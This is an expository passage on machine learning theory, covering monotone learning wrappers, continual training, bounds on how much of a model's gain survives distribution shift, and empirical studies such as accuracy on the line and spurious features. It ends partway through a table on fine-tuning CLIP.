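A wrapper is a procedure that runs an ordinary learner and decides which of its models to use. One example is Viering, Mey and Loog's hypothesis test, which accepts a new model only if it is significantly better on fresh validation data. After each comparison, the procedure adds those data to the training set so that later models still benefit from them.

The test looks only at cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Even if the new model gets all of these cases right, it needs at least five of them to pass at a significance level of 0.05, and ten at 0.0013, the level that the earlier calculation required for 40 rounds. With 20 validation cases per round, two models with similar error rates will almost never differ that much, which explains why the wrapper can get stuck. Adopting whichever model does better on the validation data avoids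 this, but Viering and colleagues show that it corresponds to a significance level of ½, so the guaranteed probability that all 40 rounds are monotone is about one in a trillion.

*Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (Mhammedi, 2020) removes the dependence on the number of rounds. Its wrapper compares the average losses of the old and new models on all the data so far, and switches only if the improvement exceeds a margin for sampling error. The margins hold for all sample sizes at once, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss never rises after some initial sample size. The wrapper's excess over the best possible loss is at most three times that of the original learner, plus a term that shrinks with more data. The wrapper may have to run the learner once for every example.

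This guarantee holds with high probability, but Loog and colleagues had asked for monotonicity on average. Mhammedi first claimed to have proved the average version too, but corrected the theorem after Olivier Bousquet and others found a mistake. The corrected theorem allows the average loss to rise by up to 1/tᵇ at example t, where b is a constant of at least 1.

*Monotone Learning* (Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues, 2022) closes this gap for classification. It shows how to convert any learning algorithm into one whose average error never rises as training data are added, for any distribution. This is difficult because a wrapper that chooses between the current model and a new one may choose the worse one. Suppose the current model has an error rate of 0.20 and the new one has 0.30. If the wrapper wrongly switches with a probability of 1 per cent, the average error rises to 0.201. Never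 switching would prevent this, but then the learner couldn't improve.

Their solution is to make the output slightly worse on purpose, by adding random noise to the predicted labels, and to reduce the noise as the data grow. Suppose the wrapper at first flips 5 per cent of the answers in a yes-or-no task, which gives the current model an error of 0.230. At the next stage it flips only 4 per cent, which gives errors of 0.224 for the current model and 0.316 for the new one. Even if the wrapper has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly choosing the new model, the average error is 0.225, which is still lower than 0.230.

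This only works if noise makes a model worse, but noise improves a model whose error rate is above one half. The wrapper therefore first compares each model with one that always gives the opposite answer, and keeps the better of the two. It also evaluates new models only at certain sample sizes. Between those sizes it does not use the extra examples, so its average error stays constant.

With m examples, the converted learner does about as well as the original would with between roughly m/30 and m examples, except for an added error term that shrinks as m grows. In the worst case, making the learner monotone could lose most of the value of the data.

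All three proofs assume that the meaning of "better" stays fixed. Viering and colleagues require independent batches from the same distribution, and Bousquet and colleagues compare average errors on the same distribution at every sample size. Mhammedi allows the cases to depend on each other and to change in distribution, provided that every possible model keeps the same expected loss given the past. He argues that the question would be meaningless under any weaker condition, but this one still excludes most real shifts. A model that never diagnoses flu has an expected loss equal to the share of flu patients, so the epidemic that raises this share from 10 to 40 per cent violates the condition.

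### Adding data from another source

Even averaging, which is globally monotone on one source, can get worse when a second source joins in. Suppose that a hospital estimates a mean from n of its own measurements with variance σ², and adds m measurements from a hospital whose mean differs by Δ. The expected squared error is then

σ²/(n + m) + (mΔ/(n + m))².

The first term falls as m grows, while the second rises. With σ² = 1 and 100 measurements of its own, the hospital starts with an error of 0.01. If Δ is 0.1, adding 100 outside measurements lowers the error to 0.0075, but adding 900 lowers it only to 0.0091. If Δ is 0.2, adding 100 raises it to 0.015.

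Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, found a similar trade-off in models that predict deaths in intensive care. They used data from 12 American hospitals, with 1,500 patient stays from each for training and 400 for testing. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. With logistic regression, adding hospital 443's data raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

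To choose which data to add, they trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. The easier this was, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to do at the other. The correlation was −0.30, which is clearly not due to chance but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Differences in age, sex, race and mortality did not correlate significantly with performance. At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture from all the hospitals left the AUC unchanged at 0.842.

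These differences are small for test sets of 400, which each contain only 20 to 40 deaths at a typical mortality of 5 to 10 per cent. Averaging over 25 models and data splits removes some of the noise. The effect also depended on the model. With an LSTM, a type of neural network, adding data from even the three least similar hospitals slightly improved results at hospital 443.

A model can also improve on average while getting worse for some patients. At hospital 199, adding data from three similar hospitals raised the AUC but lowered accuracy for the worst-served patient group from 0.75 to 0.50. At hospital 443, the same strategy raised this accuracy from 0.583 to 0.833. Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the drop.

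A model can do better when its training data differ from the cases it will meet in deployment. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) derives the best mix of training examples for a known deployment mix, assuming a learner that masters a situation the first time it sees it. Suppose that a common situation makes up 90 per cent of deployment and a rare one 10 per cent, and that the learner gets 11 examples. If the training examples follow the same proportions, 3.1 per cent of deployed cases involve a situation the learner hasn't mastered. The best mix gives the rare situation 45 per cent of the training examples and lowers this figure to 0.03 per cent.

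With very few examples, the best mix instead concentrates on common situations and may leave out rare ones. This is a very simplified model of neural networks, because in it, mastering one situation has no effect on performance in any other.

### When new data replace the old

So far, the learner has had access to all its data at once. In continual training, a model keeps its parameters and trains on new data as they arrive, often without the old data. Its performance on the old data can then decline, which researchers call forgetting.

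In Novikov's model, a learning curve can fall only if the learner forgets or conditions change. The regression learner above shows that this is true in general only if forgetting is defined broadly. At the twelfth example, the learner may get worse at predicting the rare case, even though that case is still in its training set, because one slope has to fit both kinds of case and the common kind now outweighs the rare one. A neural network's parameters also serve many tasks at once, so changing them for one task affects the others.

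As noted for gradient descent, a small step on new data raises the old loss when the old gradient g and the new gradient h conflict, so that g·h is negative. An algorithm can then remove the conflicting part of the update by using

h − (g·h/‖g‖²)g

in place of h. For g = (1, 0) and h = (−1, 2), this gives (0, 2), which leaves the old loss unchanged to first order. Curvature can still raise it, so a guarantee needs the stricter condition from the descent lemma. The method also fails when it is most needed. A model that has fully learned the old data is at a minimum, where g is zero, so there is no conflict to detect and nothing to remove. Any step away from the minimum can then raise the old loss.

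Replay, the practice of mixing old examples into the new training data, has the same weakness at the start. Take a model with two parameters, x and y, an old loss of ½(x − y)² and a new loss of ½(x − 1)². Training begins at x = y = 0, where the old loss is zero. Both losses are zero at x = y = 1, so the tasks are fully compatible. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent gives:

| Steps | Old loss without replay | Old loss with replay | New loss with replay |
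|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.162 | 0.041 | 0.154 |
| 50 | 0.495 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Without replay, x moves to 1 while y stays at 0, and the model never recovers its old performance. With replay, the old loss rises for eight steps and then returns to zero. The first step comes entirely from the new data because the old gradient is zero, and y starts to follow only after x has moved. Tripling the weight on the old loss lowers its peak to 0.009 but doesn't prevent the rise. Researchers call this temporary drop in old performance the stability gap, and they have also seen it in neural networks that use replay. It is consistent with the descent lemma because the lemma applies to the sum of the two losses, which falls at every step, and not to each loss separately.

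Replay from a small memory also weakens the link between training loss and expected loss. In the convex example with L = 1 and η = 0.01, 50,000 steps on 10,000 examples gave a stability bound of 0.1. The same number of steps on 500 stored examples gives a bound of 2, which places no limit on a loss between 0 and 1. The model may memorise the stored examples while it forgets the rest of the old data.

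For a language model, the old data include so much pretraining text that fine-tuning can replay only a small part of it. If neither that part nor the new data contain examples of an ability, the training loss does not measure that ability, and can fall at every step while the ability disappears.

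## How much of a proven gain survives on a different distribution?

Suppose a proof or a test on fresh data has established that a new model has a lower expected loss than the old one on a distribution P. On a different distribution Q, the gain may shrink or disappear, or the new model may do worse than the old one.

### A limit on the lost gain

For each case, let g be the old model's loss minus the new model's loss, so that g is positive where the new model is better. The gain on a distribution is the average of g. A shift from P to Q takes probability away from some cases and gives it to others, and the total amount moved is the total variation distance, TV. At worst, all of it moves from the cases with the largest g to those with the smallest. Therefore

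gain on Q ≥ gain on P − (largest g − smallest g) × TV(P, Q).

For example, suppose that a new flu model lowers the loss by 0.10 for adults and raises it by 0.20 for children. If 10 per cent of patients are children, the gain is 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.07. Each percentage point that shifts from adults to children lowers the gain by 0.003, so the gain vanishes when children make up one third of the patients. The total variation distance is then 0.233, and multiplying it by the range of g, 0.30, gives 0.07. The inequality gives the exact point where the gain vanishes because the shift moves probability directly from the group with the higher gain to the group with the lower one.

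This calculation assumes that the average g within each group stays the same. Without that assumption, the inequality has to use the full range of g, which in a yes-or-no task is 2, from −1 (only the new model is wrong) to 1 (only the old one is wrong). It then guarantees that a gain of 0.07 stays positive only up to a distance of 0.035.

Cases on which the two models have the same loss contribute nothing to the gain. If the clinic starts to see many elderly patients, for whom both models give the same answers, the gain shrinks but stays positive as long as the mix of other patients stays the same. Suppose the new model corrects the old one on 2.5 per cent of cases and introduces an error on 0.5 per cent. The total variation bound guarantees that this gain of 0.02 stays positive only up to a distance of 0.01. But the gain also stays positive under any shift in which the frequency of each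 case the models disagree on rises or falls by a factor of at most 2.2, however the frequencies of the other 97 per cent change.

Disagreement is also easy to measure, because measuring it requires no labels. If the two models give different answers on 1 per cent of a large sample from Q, the new model's error rate on Q can be at most about one percentage point higher than the old one's.

### The domain adaptation bound

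Disagreement between models is also the basis of the best-known bound on error under distribution shift. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) consider a classifier trained on P, the source, and used on Q, the target. They prove that

error on Q ≤ error on P + discrepancy + λ.

The discrepancy compares the inputs of the two distributions. Any two models in the set the learner can choose from disagree at some rate on P and at some rate on Q. The discrepancy is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the set achieves. It is large if the labelling changes, or if no model in the set has low error on both distributions.

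For the proof, let h be the trained model and h* the model that achieves λ. The error of h on Q is at most the error of h* on Q plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on Q. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on P by at most the discrepancy. On P, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors.

Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate the discrepancy if the set of models isn't too complex. This is an advantage over total variation distance, which can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. But estimating λ requires labels from Q.

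Training that lowers the error on P also lowers this upper bound, but the error on Q may still rise. Suppose that the discrepancy is 0.10 and λ is 0.04, and that a new model reduces the source error from 0.15 to 0.10. The bound on the target error falls from 0.29 to 0.24. The actual target error could rise from 0.12 to 0.20 without violating either bound. Exchanging the roles of P and Q gives a lower limit on the old model's target error, and combining the two limits gives

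gain on Q ≥ gain on P − 2 × (discrepancy + λ).

In this example, the bound would guarantee an improvement only if the source error fell by more than 0.28.

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the source error from the bound by changing the training goal. The model must disagree with each candidate h′ on the source inputs at most as often as h′ is wrong there, plus a small ε. In the last step of the proof, its disagreement with h* on P is then at most the error of h* plus ε, so the target error is at most discrepancy + λ + ε. Training error doesn't appear in this bound, so lowering it further doesn't by itself strengthen the guarantee.

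For each candidate, a related condition compares how much the model disagrees with it on the target inputs to the candidate's source error. A learner can check this condition without target labels and can refuse to output a model if the condition fails, but it must accept if the two input distributions are the same. The check can be slow. For linear classifiers with d Gaussian inputs, Stavropoulos proves that a broad class of algorithms, including gradient descent, needs time at least d raised to a power proportional to 1/ε.

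### What no learner can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that a good model can fail under covariate shift, where only the inputs change. In its simplest example, the inputs are closely spaced points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. No point occurs in both, so the labels never conflict and the shift counts as covariate shift. The available models are thresholds, which answer 1 below some value and 0 above it. Two thresholds disagree only on an interval, and every interval contains nearly equal shares of the odd and even points, so the discrepancy is close to zero. Yet the best model on the source is wrong on nearly all of the target.

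A better learning algorithm can't solve this problem. The learner sees labelled odd points and unlabelled even points, and these data are equally consistent with every even point having the label 1 and every even point having the label 0. Any model's error rates on the even points in these two cases add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. The theorem is that for every learner and every sample size, some labelling gives a target error of at least ½ with probability at least ½. This can happen when the discrepancy is tiny but λ may be large, or when λ is tiny but the discrepancy is large. Assuming covariate shift doesn't remove the need for both a small discrepancy and a small λ.

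The argument also applies to improvements, because if two models disagree on the even points, their ranking in the first world reverses in the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states the general principle that source data can't determine labels for inputs that never occur in the source. If such inputs make up 30 per cent of the target and nothing else constrains their labels, every model has an error rate of at least 0.15 in at least one possible world.

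Stronger assumptions help, but learning can still require a lot of data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) assume, among other things, that one of a small set of models is perfect on the target. Even then, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of these can be unlabelled target examples, which are often much cheaper to collect than labelled ones.

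Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case results put too much weight on rare, hard problems. They instead average the target error over a probability distribution of possible problems. The best learner then assigns each target input its most probable label given the data. If two labels have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, this guess is wrong 30 per cent of the time. They prove that such remaining uncertainty sets a lower limit on any learner's error, even with unlimited source data. This approach is limited because nobody knows the distribution over problems in practice.

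Guarantees for individual predictions can survive any change in the inputs. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) certify a prediction only if every candidate rule that fits the training data gives the same answer. Suppose the true rule is a threshold, the largest training input with label 1 is 0.60, and the smallest with label 0 is 0.64. The learner can then certify its answers everywhere except between these two values. Another training example can only rule out candidates, so the certified region never shrinks and its share of any distribution never falls, which is a form of monotone improvement under every covariate shift. However, the region may contain few of the cases in Q, and the certificates can be wrong if the true rule is not among the candidates.

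### Importance weighting

If only the inputs change and P covers all the inputs in Q, old data can show whether a gain survives. Importance weighting gives each input x the weight

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x).

The weighted average of g over P equals its plain average over Q, because P(x)w(x) = Q(x). If the share of children at the clinic rises from 10 to 40 per cent, each child in the old data gets a weight of 4 and each adult a weight of ⅔. The weighted gain is 0.9 × ⅔ × 0.10 − 0.1 × 4 × 0.20 = −0.02, so the new model is now worse than the old one.

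The estimate is correct on average but noisier than an unweighted one. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that the variance of the weights is the average squared weight minus 1. In the clinic example, the average squared weight is 0.9 × (⅔)² + 0.1 × 4² = 2. The main term of their error bound depends on the number of examples divided by the average squared weight, so 1,000 weighted examples are worth about 500 drawn directly from Q. With 1,000 examples, the bound at 95 per cent confidence still allows a model's true loss on Q to exceed the weighted estimate by 0.12, six times the overall difference of 0.02 between the two flu models on Q.

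The weights can vary much more than this. If both distributions are Gaussian, the variance of the weights is infinite unless the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. In tests by Cortes and colleagues with mixtures of Gaussians, learning with importance weights succeeded fairly quickly when the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's. At 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50 per cent with 5,000 training points. A narrow source produces very few points in the outer regions of a wide target, and those few get such large weights that they largely determine the result.

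A common remedy is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which brings them closer to 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between correcting the shift and limiting the variance. With a power of ½, the weights in the clinic example become 2 for children and 0.82 for adults. After rescaling to an average of 1, they correspond to a clinic where 21 per cent of patients are children, and the estimated gain is 0.036. This estimate is less noisy, but it is positive even though the new model is worse.

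Features unrelated to the label can also add to the variance. For example, a new clinic's patients may come from different postcodes, which changes the weights even if postcode doesn't affect who has flu. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, first learn a lower-dimensional representation that keeps the information about the label, and then compute the weights there. If n is the number of examples, β measures smoothness, and the inputs and representation have p and d dimensions, their bound on the excess error shrinks as n^(−β/(2β+d)) instead of n^(−β/(2β+p)), apart from logarithmic factors. For β = 2, p = 20 and d = 2, halving the bound takes about 8 times as much data instead of about 4,000 times. These rates assume that the representation loses nothing relevant. If it loses something relevant, the relation between representation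 and label may differ between source and target, and the weights can't correct that.

In practice, the weights are estimates. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much existing theory assumes the weights either have an upper limit or are known exactly. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) analyses a method that cancels the leading error from estimated weights by adding a preliminary regression model.

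Choosing a model by weighted error can backfire when P covers the target region only approximately. In another example from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their labels are 1 except between 0.85 and 0.95, where they are 0. The target inputs all lie above 0.95. Without weighting, the best threshold is 0.85, which predicts 0 on the whole target. With weighting, the learner moves the threshold to 1 and predicts 1 there. Weighting therefore lowers the target error from 1 to 0 if the target labels are 1, but raises it from 0 to 1 if they are 0. The learner sees the same data in both cases, and both are compatible with covariate shift if the target points all lie between source points, as in the odd-and-even example.

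### When the two errors fall together

Under some conditions, a lower error on P guarantees a lower error on Q. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2022) proves this for linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of the input features. The learner fits the weights to data from P with a ridge penalty, which penalizes their squared size. The inputs are Gaussian, and the results hold in the limit where the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion.

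In this limit, the fitted coefficients equal a times the true ones plus random noise of size c. The training loss, the strength of the penalty, the number of examples and the noise in the labels affect the result only through a and c. Apart from constant factors, and if Q contains no directions of variation that P lacks, the squared errors are

error on P = (1 − a)² + c²,

error on Q = γ(1 − a)² + κc².

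Here γ and κ describe how much the inputs of Q vary, relative to those of P. For γ, the measurement gives more weight to features with large true coefficients, and for κ it treats all features alike. If γ = κ, the error on Q is proportional to the error on P, and every improvement carries over. Otherwise it may not:

| Model | (1 − a)² | c² | Error on P | Error on Q if γ = 1 and κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
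| Strong penalty | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Weak penalty | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Weakening the penalty brings the coefficients closer to their true size but makes them noisier. This improves the model on P but makes it worse on Q, where the noise counts three times as much.

The result for classification is stronger. A linear classifier uses only the sign of the weighted sum, so multiplying all its coefficients by a positive number changes nothing, and its error rate depends only on the ratio c/a. Because a single number determines both error rates, they rise and fall together for any γ and κ. If Q contains no new directions, the relation is

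tan(π × error on Q) = √(κ/γ) × tan(π × error on P).

With κ/γ = 3, reducing the error rate on P from 0.20 to 0.10 reduces it on Q from 0.29 to 0.16. If Q does contain new directions, the errors still fall together, but the error on Q can't fall to zero.

This guarantee applies only to the error rate. The logistic and hinge losses also depend on the size of the coefficients, and LeJeune and colleagues show that these losses need not fall together on P and Q. Selecting a model by validation loss can therefore be riskier than selecting by error rate. With some other penalties, such as one on the absolute size of the coefficients, the relation holds only if γ = κ. The theory also assumes fixed features, but a neural network's features change as it trains.

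Testing on several distributions gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the type of model. The gain on a mixture of distributions is the weighted average of the gains on each, so a flu model that is better for both adults and children is better whatever the share of children. *Hedging on the Frontier* (Wegel, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) studies a more general condition called weak monotonicity: a model that is at least as good as another on every benchmark in a set is also at least as good on the new task. It also measures how much of an improvement carries over. If a model improves by at least t on every benchmark, it improves by at least t on any mixture of them. On other tasks, the guaranteed improvement may be smaller or absent. With more benchmarks, fewer models are better than another on all of them, so weak monotonicity is easier to satisfy but applies to fewer comparisons.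 Weak monotonicity held only approximately on two collections of benchmarks for language and vision-language models.

### The smallest harmful shift

The size of a future shift is hard to predict, but people can often say how much loss they would tolerate. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, therefore set a limit y on the average cost and look for the smallest shift that reaches it. They call the size of this shift the system's stability, which is yet another meaning of the word. They measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of log(Q/P) over cases from Q. If R is the cost of a case, then

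stability = smallest KL(Q‖P) for which the average of R on Q is at least y

= largest value of θy − log(average of exp(θR) on P), over all θ.

The second form is easy to estimate from test data, because it only requires a search over one number, θ. The worst-case distribution multiplies the probability of each case by a factor proportional to exp(θR), so high-loss cases become more common.

This measure can also show how fragile a gain is. Let R be the new model's loss minus the old one's, and set y to 0, the point where the gain disappears. The table compares the flu model with another new version with the same gain on P.

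| New version | Gain on P | Share of the worse group at which the gain vanishes | TV | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better by 0.10 on 90% of cases, worse by 0.20 on 10% | 0.07 | 33% | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Better by 0.08 on 99% of cases, worse by 0.92 on 1% | 0.07 | 8% | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The two versions would score the same on an ordinary test, but a much smaller shift would cancel the second version's gain. Namkoong and colleagues give a real example. They trained two classifiers to predict who uses healthcare services, and the two had nearly the same accuracy on unseen data from 2015 but diverged sharply in later years. In the team's experiments, the most stable designs performed well across a range of real and simulated shifts.

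Stability against severe losses is hard to estimate because it depends on rare, high-loss cases. For exponentially distributed losses with a mean of 1, halving the estimation error takes about 4 times as much data if the loss limit is 2, and about 16 times as much if it is 4.

The measure also covers only shifts that change how common existing cases are. If Q contains cases that are impossible under P, the divergence is infinite, so the search excludes the shift, however harmful it is. The same applies to cases missing from a finite test set. A sample of 100 cases has a 37 per cent chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population. In a sample that missed this group, the second version in the table would improve on every case, and its estimated stability would be infinite.

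## Do gains in training conditions carry over to new conditions in practice?

The bounds for distribution shift allow the error on Q to rise while the error on P falls. In measurements on real data, the two errors have often fallen together, with important exceptions.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They trained each model on one distribution, then tested it on new examples from both that distribution and a shifted one. For CIFAR-10, one shifted test set was CIFAR-10.2, which other researchers had built in nearly the same way as the original. Another shift was from satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013 to images from 2016 to 2018.

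In a plot of each model's accuracy on the original data against its accuracy on the shifted data, the points lay close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation among 1,060 models for CIFAR-10.2, and 98.4 per cent among 162 models for the satellite images. Accuracy was usually lower on the shifted data, but models that did better on the original data tended to do better on the shifted data too. Longer training, more examples and different settings moved models along the line.

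The fit is this close only when the axes are rescaled with the probit transform, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability a. An accuracy of 0.5 maps to 0, while 0.84 maps to about 1 and 0.977 to about 2. This stretches the scale near an accuracy of 1, where a gain of one percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors.

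A simple model shows where the line and its slope could come from. Suppose that two equally common classes have Gaussian inputs with means μ and −μ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with coefficients θ predicts the class from the sign of θ·x. Its probit accuracy is the average score for the correct class divided by the score's standard deviation, θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖). Now let the shift multiply μ by α, multiply σ by γ, and add to μ a vector of length β in a random direction Δ. Then

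Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ‖θ‖).

In d dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is typically of order 1/√d. When d is large, all linear classifiers therefore lie close to a line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, raising the accuracy on P from 0.90 to 0.95 raises it on Q from 0.815 to 0.875.

The argument fails if Δ depends on the classifier, as when an adversary chooses the shift. It also fails if the noise changes more in some directions than in others. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. The line explained only 44 per cent of the variation when the noise was equal in all directions, but 93 per cent when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

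Even a very good fit doesn't guarantee that a small improvement carries over. Suppose the shifted accuracies of a group of models have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale, and the line explains 98 per cent of their variation. The typical distance from the line is then 0.07, or about 2.5 percentage points at an accuracy of 0.70, so an update that gains one point on P could easily lose accuracy on Q.

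### Effective robustness

If better models usually do better under shift anyway, a method that claims to improve robustness should do more than move a model along the line. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore defines effective robustness as

accuracy on Q − accuracy on Q that the line predicts from accuracy on P.

The line is based on standard models, which use no special method for robustness. Effective robustness alone can be misleading, because a model can rise above the line by getting worse on P. For example, with the slope of 0.7, suppose a new method lowers a model's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.80 on P and from 0.815 to 0.75 on Q. The line predicts an accuracy of 0.722 on Q for the new model, so its effective robustness is 0.028, even though it does worse than the original model on both distributions. The paper therefore also reports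 relative robustness, the change in accuracy on Q that a method causes, which is −0.065 here. Few of the 204 models it tested had positive values for both measures, and none had large values for both.

### A feature that stops working

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube. The tube is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that needn't hold elsewhere.

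Suppose a model that relies on the appearance of the lung is right on 85 per cent of images everywhere, while one that relies on the tube is right on 95 per cent of training images and 90 per cent of images at a second hospital. Untreated patients have no tube, so the model that relies on it classifies them all as healthy. If half of them have a collapsed lung, its accuracy is 50 per cent. The table shows the accuracy of models that rely on the tube for a randomly chosen share of images and on the lung for the rest.

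| Share judged by the tube | Training hospital | Second hospital | Untreated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 90% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 50% |

Half of each gain in training carries over to the second hospital. Among untreated patients, performance falls by 3.5 points for each point gained in training. Training only on data from the training hospital encourages the model to rely on the tube.

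*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation of a stronger reversal. Shape reliably predicted the label in all conditions, while colour matched the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. As p rose to 0.98, an ordinary learner's training accuracy approached 99 per cent and its test accuracy fell to 14 per cent. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85 per cent in both training and test.

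### Real data that reverse the line

The clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' study was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from breast cancer patients in which a model has to detect tumours. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models that were 95 per cent accurate at the hospitals they were trained on were between about 50 and 95 per cent accurate at a new one.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined this case in more detail in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data for each, which gave 1,000 models. Among models built on the same network, those with higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals usually had lower accuracy at the new one. The differences at the familiar hospitals were small, so the team also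 trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed the classifiers in each set to use different features. These covered a wider range of accuracies and showed the trade-off clearly. They also showed a trend in which accuracy rose at both the familiar and new hospitals. This suggests that accuracy at the new hospital first improves and then declines as a model fits the familiar ones more closely.

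Teney and colleagues found inverse relations, to varying extents, between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy under shift on four of five further datasets. They also showed how earlier work could have missed these relations. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical band instead of downward trends. When the relation is inverse, choosing a model by its accuracy on the training distribution can discard the models that do best under shift.

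Wrong training labels can also reverse the relation between accuracy before and after a shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 models to recognise what satellite images show, using training data in which the region was a spurious clue to the label. With clean labels, models that were more accurate before the shift were also more accurate after it. When they corrupted each training label with probability 0.5, the relation became nearly inverse among models that fitted all the labels. It stayed positive, though weaker, among models that had not fitted every noisy label, for example because training stopped early.

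They explain that a model memorises wrong labels by using features irrelevant to the task. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of k irrelevant features a weight of 0.1, and a shift moves each feature by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by 0.05k, so a correct decision with a score of 1 stays correct if k is 10, but not if k is 40. More data can make this worse, because if the share of wrong labels is fixed, the model has more of them to memorise. In a simulated linear task with noisy labels, a larger training set improved accuracy on the training distribution and reduced it on the shifted one.

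### Benchmarks and averages that hide reversals

Many benchmarks show a rising line even though reversals are possible. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because the shifts in most popular benchmarks don't make spurious features harmful. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on such features, and show that the line disappears when these conditions hold. In the chest-tube example, a benchmark built from the second hospital would show a perfect rising line and favour the model that relies entirely on the tube. The line would correctly describe performance at that hospital, but it wouldn't show how well the models work for untreated patients.

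Even when models with higher accuracy in training conditions also tend to do better in new conditions overall, the reverse can hold for large groups of examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for such groups. For chest X-rays, the correlation across models between the two accuracies was 0.86 on the full shifted test set of 71,433 images, but −0.60 on a selected group of 55,000 of them. This is possible because large gains on the remaining images can outweigh small losses on the selected ones. If a model with higher accuracy in training conditions scores 1 point lower than another model on 77 per cent of the shifted images and 10 points higher on the rest, its average accuracy on them is still 1.5 points higher.

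The search was designed to find negative correlations, so finding some is less surprising than it sounds. But the team tested the selected examples on models that had not been used to select them. The correlation stayed positive for randomly chosen examples and was close to zero for the examples that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlations. The selected examples made up anywhere from 6 per cent of one test set to about three quarters of the X-rays.

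Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, overstated the measurements when she told Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 per cent of new data. These percentages are for groups with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, and a correlation of −0.3 is weak enough that the best model on average could also do well on the group.

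### Fine-tuning that lowers accuracy elsewhere

Fine-tuning can improve a model on its new training distribution while making it worse on others. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* using CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions from the web. CLIP can classify photographs without further training by comparing them with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". They fine-tuned it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested it on ImageNet and five shifted versions. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

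| Model | ImageNet | New photographs collected in the same way | Sketches | Photographs that an older network got wrong | Average of all five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6 | 70.5 | 60.9 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
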